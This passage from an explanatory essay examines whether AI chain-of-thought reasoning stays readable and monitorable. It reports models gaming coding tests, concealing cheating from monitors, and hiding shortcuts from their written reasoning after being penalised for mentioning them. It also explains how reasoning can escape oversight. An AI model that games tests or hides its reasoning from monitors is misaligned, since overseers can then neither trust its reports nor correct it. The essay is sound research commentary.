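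reward = (1 / output length) × [log P(output after its own chain) − log(average P(output after each chain))]

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after three others. The average is 0.25, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If the output is equally likely after all four chains, the reward is zero, because its own chain makes it no more likely than the others do.

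The method concentrates on the least informative chains, so the model can't raise its average by improving those that are already good. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, which discourages it from inventing a private code. Training doesn't involve a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular one.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a model that they had trained to cheat on coding tests and hide this from a monitor. The new training changed its behaviour as well as its reasoning:

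| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that pass all tests, including hidden ones | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating programs that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other programs that it wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Longer reasoning alone did not explain the improvement, because training the model to write equally long chains raised the share the monitor caught to only 3.9%.

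Anwar and colleagues also gave the new chains of thought to the original model, which wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% after its own chains. This is direct evidence that the written reasoning influenced the programs, and it shows that the original model could already write correct code when given better reasoning.

The method also partly repaired reasoning that had become too brief. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains on science questions, which lowered another language model's ratings of how readable and complete the chains were. Applying the method then recovered 56% of the lost quality while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

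The researchers measured faithfulness separately by cutting reasoning chains short and checking how much the outcome changed. In the coding experiment, the reasoning influenced the output more and agreed with it more often. In tests with harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting whether the model would give a safe response, but the measured influence of the reasoning did not increase. Instead, the model became less likely to write a plan to comply and then give a safe answer.

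Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown whether these gains persist under further training or deliberate attempts to evade a monitor. They also used language models to judge readability and detect misbehaviour, so they have not tested whether people find the new reasoning easier to check.

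## What deployed systems show about readable reasoning

People already use AI systems whose reasoning they can read. Elicit, the research assistant that Ought built, has readable steps because people designed them. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, developed theirs through training. They first learned to write from human text, and developers then trained them to reason, largely by rewarding results.

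### Elicit's designed steps

Elicit became a separate company in 2023. Its systematic review tool, launched in 2025, follows the same order as Ought's literature review process. The tool searches for papers, screens them against a list of criteria, extracts data into a table with a row for each paper, and writes a report.

Suppose someone uses it to answer Ought's question about iron supplements. They can read the screening criteria and remove the one that excludes observational studies. If the table gives a trial's dose as 65 mg a day, they can open the quotation supporting that figure, see that participants took 65 mg every other day, and correct the table.

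The user can't see why the model chose that quotation. The tool can give a written reason, but a model writes that too, and it may be no more faithful than Claude's account of carrying the one. This matters less here than elsewhere, because the user can ignore the reason and check the quotation against the paper. Omissions are harder to catch. If the model misses a paragraph about side effects, the user can't tell from the quotations it did choose. Ought's judges of film reviews also tended to overlook missing evidence.

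The main stages in Ought's design have lasted better than the smaller steps. For example, there is much less reason to ask the same question of every paragraph now that models can read a whole paper. The stages probably survive because customers need them. Researchers who publish a systematic review are expected to report how many papers they excluded and why, whether a person or a model did the reading. Ought had feared that pressure for better results would blur the boundaries between a system's parts, but in this field readers expect a record of the process, which helps keep those parts separate.

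### Why frontier models write readable reasoning

People can often follow a frontier model's reasoning even though nobody laid out the steps for it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations.

Part of their explanation concerns the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. Each time a transformer writes a token, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers and can't go back down. If an early layer needs a result from a late one, the model has to write the result out and read it back in.

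Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. The model can do 100 steps without writing anything. A calculation of 1,000 steps takes ten passes through the layers, so the model has to write something down at least nine times along the way. Real models don't divide their work so neatly, but they can also do only a limited number of dependent steps without writing something down.

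The limit forces a model to write, but the model could use ordinary words as a private code that people couldn't understand. Korbak and colleagues think current models rarely do this because predicting human text has given them a strong tendency to use language as people do. The same tendency leads models to write out reasoning they could have done silently. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. A monitor that depends on this habit is less secure than one that depends on the limit, because a model can lose the habit while its abilities stay the same.

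Korbak and colleagues give four reasons why readable reasoning might not last:

- Developers may do far more reinforcement learning on outcomes, which gives a model no reason to stay readable as long as its answers are right. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English with Chinese, had already drifted in this way.
- Developers may grade the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or to remove offensive content. The model may then write what the grader likes, whatever led to its answer.
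- Training on answers can change the reasoning indirectly, since the same network writes both. Developers who read the reasoning to find cheating, fix the task and train again may also end up selecting models whose cheating doesn't show.
- New architectures may let models do more steps before they have to write anything.

Grading the reasoning is a form of process supervision, so the method Ought recommended for making AI understandable could make frontier models harder to understand. Korbak and colleagues still wrote that it might lead models to reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to judge, and that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return for much better behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise wrote that process supervision may be the right approach even if it makes reasoning harder to monitor.

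They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. They did not recommend for or against showing users the reasoning. Showing it could let users report problems, but embarrassing passages might push developers to train the reasoning to look safe.

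### Signs of decline in 2026

At first the evidence was reassuring. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to make models harder to monitor. In March 2026, it found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, while longer reasoning and more post-training (the training that follows learning from text) reduced it. OpenAI judged that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk at that point.

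Eight months later, OpenAI was less optimistic in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The paper examines how well models can reason without writing their steps and how well they can control what they write, since both abilities could make written reasoning less informative. OpenAI found that better text prediction during pretraining and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase models' control over what they write.

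OpenAI measured prediction by perplexity, which is lower for models that predict text better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. A plausible reason why lower perplexity would go with better unwritten reasoning is that authors leave out steps their readers can supply. If a textbook prints 17 × 45 = 765 without the working, a model can predict the 765 only by remembering it or by multiplying internally. Models that learn to write out their reasoning from human text therefore also learn to do some of it silently, much as people say fewer steps aloud with practice.

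The finding about reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March finding that models with more post-training had less control. But post-training includes several kinds of training, and the effect may depend on which kind a developer uses and how much. The March result was also a poor guide to later models.

OpenAI acknowledges that both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability. A model that can solve a problem silently or leave something out of its reasoning may still write out every step. But the argument that models must write their reasoning down applies only to tasks they can't do silently. As models get better at unwritten reasoning, that argument covers fewer tasks, and monitoring depends more on models' habit of writing out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

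GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, made this a public debate. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) describes the model as more capable but harder to monitor. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of both the 2025 position paper and the November study, warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored.

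Astra's architecture may be part of the explanation. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. With four loops, the 100-layer model in the example above could do 400 steps between tokens, so it could finish the 1,000-step calculation after writing something down twice instead of nine times.

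The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked these abilities in the models it tests before release. In May 2026, it warned that AI systems were likely to become harder to oversee. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

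According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested earlier, the figure was at most about 6 minutes.

These times measure how hard the problems are for people, which may differ from how many steps a model needs. A student might spend half an hour on dead ends, while a model that recognises the type of problem could go almost straight to the answer. Still, the rise is large, and AISI rated the old and new models on the same scale. Someone checking one of Astra's silent solutions would have only the answer.

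Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they struggled to keep it out over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that this test used explicit instructions and that AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

The main readers of this text are other AI systems rather than people. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI system to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning.

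### Two accidents in training

Developers have good reason not to experiment on the reasoning of their main models, so accidents are useful evidence of what happens when reasoning is graded during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected results.

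Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

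If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned fell by only a tenth. The much larger fall in shortcut-related words suggests the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it mentioned. Anyone who judged the run by those words would have thought the penalty was working, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

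In a comparable run after Google had stopped the reasoning from being visible in this way, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The quoted passage doesn't include how the shortcuts themselves changed in that run, so the penalty may have slowed their growth, sped it up or made no difference. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

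OpenAI reported the same kind of accident in 2026. It had mistakenly graded chains of thought in some of its training, a practice it considers one of the clearest risks to monitorability. It investigated and found no clear loss of monitorability.

Several things might explain the different results. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so a model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning them. A grader that saw the reasoning but judged something else, such as the answer's helpfulness, would give a model less reason to hide shortcuts. The amount of training affected also matters, because a few graded examples among many ungraded ones might change little. The companies also looked for damage in different ways, which could affect what they found. Google counted shortcuts taken without being mentioned within the affected run, where any effect should be strongest, whereas a broad set of monitorability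 tests could miss a change confined to one kind of behaviour.

The models may also have differed from the start. According to Cheng, Gemini models generally have more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models. A model with more control could presumably learn to leave something out more easily. No one has tested these explanations against each other, and finding "no clear loss" doesn't rule out a small loss.

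### What this means for process supervision

The Google accident shows a weakness in grading a model's reasoning when the model can leave some of it unwritten. Suppose a coding model writes "I'll return the expected results for these tests" and is penalized for it. It can avoid the next penalty by solving the problem properly, or by still returning the expected results but leaving out the sentence. A grader that reads only the reasoning gives both the same score, and leaving out the sentence is usually easier.

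This is a weaker objection to some kinds of process supervision than to others. Lightman and colleagues used their step grader only to choose between finished solutions, so the model that wrote them had no incentive to change its reasoning. The grader also checked for mistakes in mathematics, where a model that leaves out a faulty step usually still has to reach the right answer. The risk is greatest when the grader penalises an intention that the model can act on without stating it.

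Elicit's stages are less exposed to this problem because each one passes on only what it has written. If the screening stage leaves a trial off its list, later stages can't use that trial, so a person who grades the list is grading something that affects the report. A frontier model, however, can use information that it never wrote in its chain of thought. A stage of Elicit may run on a model that reasons before it answers, and engineers who trained that model by grading its reasoning would face the same problem as Google.

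Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer could accept some loss of monitorability if process supervision made a model behave much better. But it is hard to know whether behaviour has improved. In Google's run, the solutions gave evidence that shortcuts had increased, while the reasoning suggested that they had decreased. Developers who want to grade reasoning therefore need another way to check behaviour. This is hardest to find for tasks whose results are difficult to judge, which are the tasks where Ought most wanted to use process supervision.

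### What observation can't settle

Outsiders see only what developers choose to measure and release. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much monitors benefit from reading the reasoning. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none had published all four. Even developers can miss a change they have no test for. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its reasoning, but nobody knew this at release because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

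The two accidents may not be typical either, since nobody outside the companies can count the accidents that developers missed or kept to themselves.

It is also hard to tell why one model's reasoning is less readable than another's. A new model usually differs from the last one in pretraining, reinforcement learning and training data, and sometimes in architecture. For example, draganover shows that models with lower perplexity do better without written reasoning, but some of that relationship could come from other improvements made at the same time. Separating these causes takes training runs that differ in only one respect, which few people outside the large developers can afford. Google's two runs came close to isolating the effect of grading, but only on a small scale.

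Elicit's design is hard to judge for the same reason. A user who gets better tables than in 2022 can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the way people divided the work and how much comes from the stronger models that now do each part.
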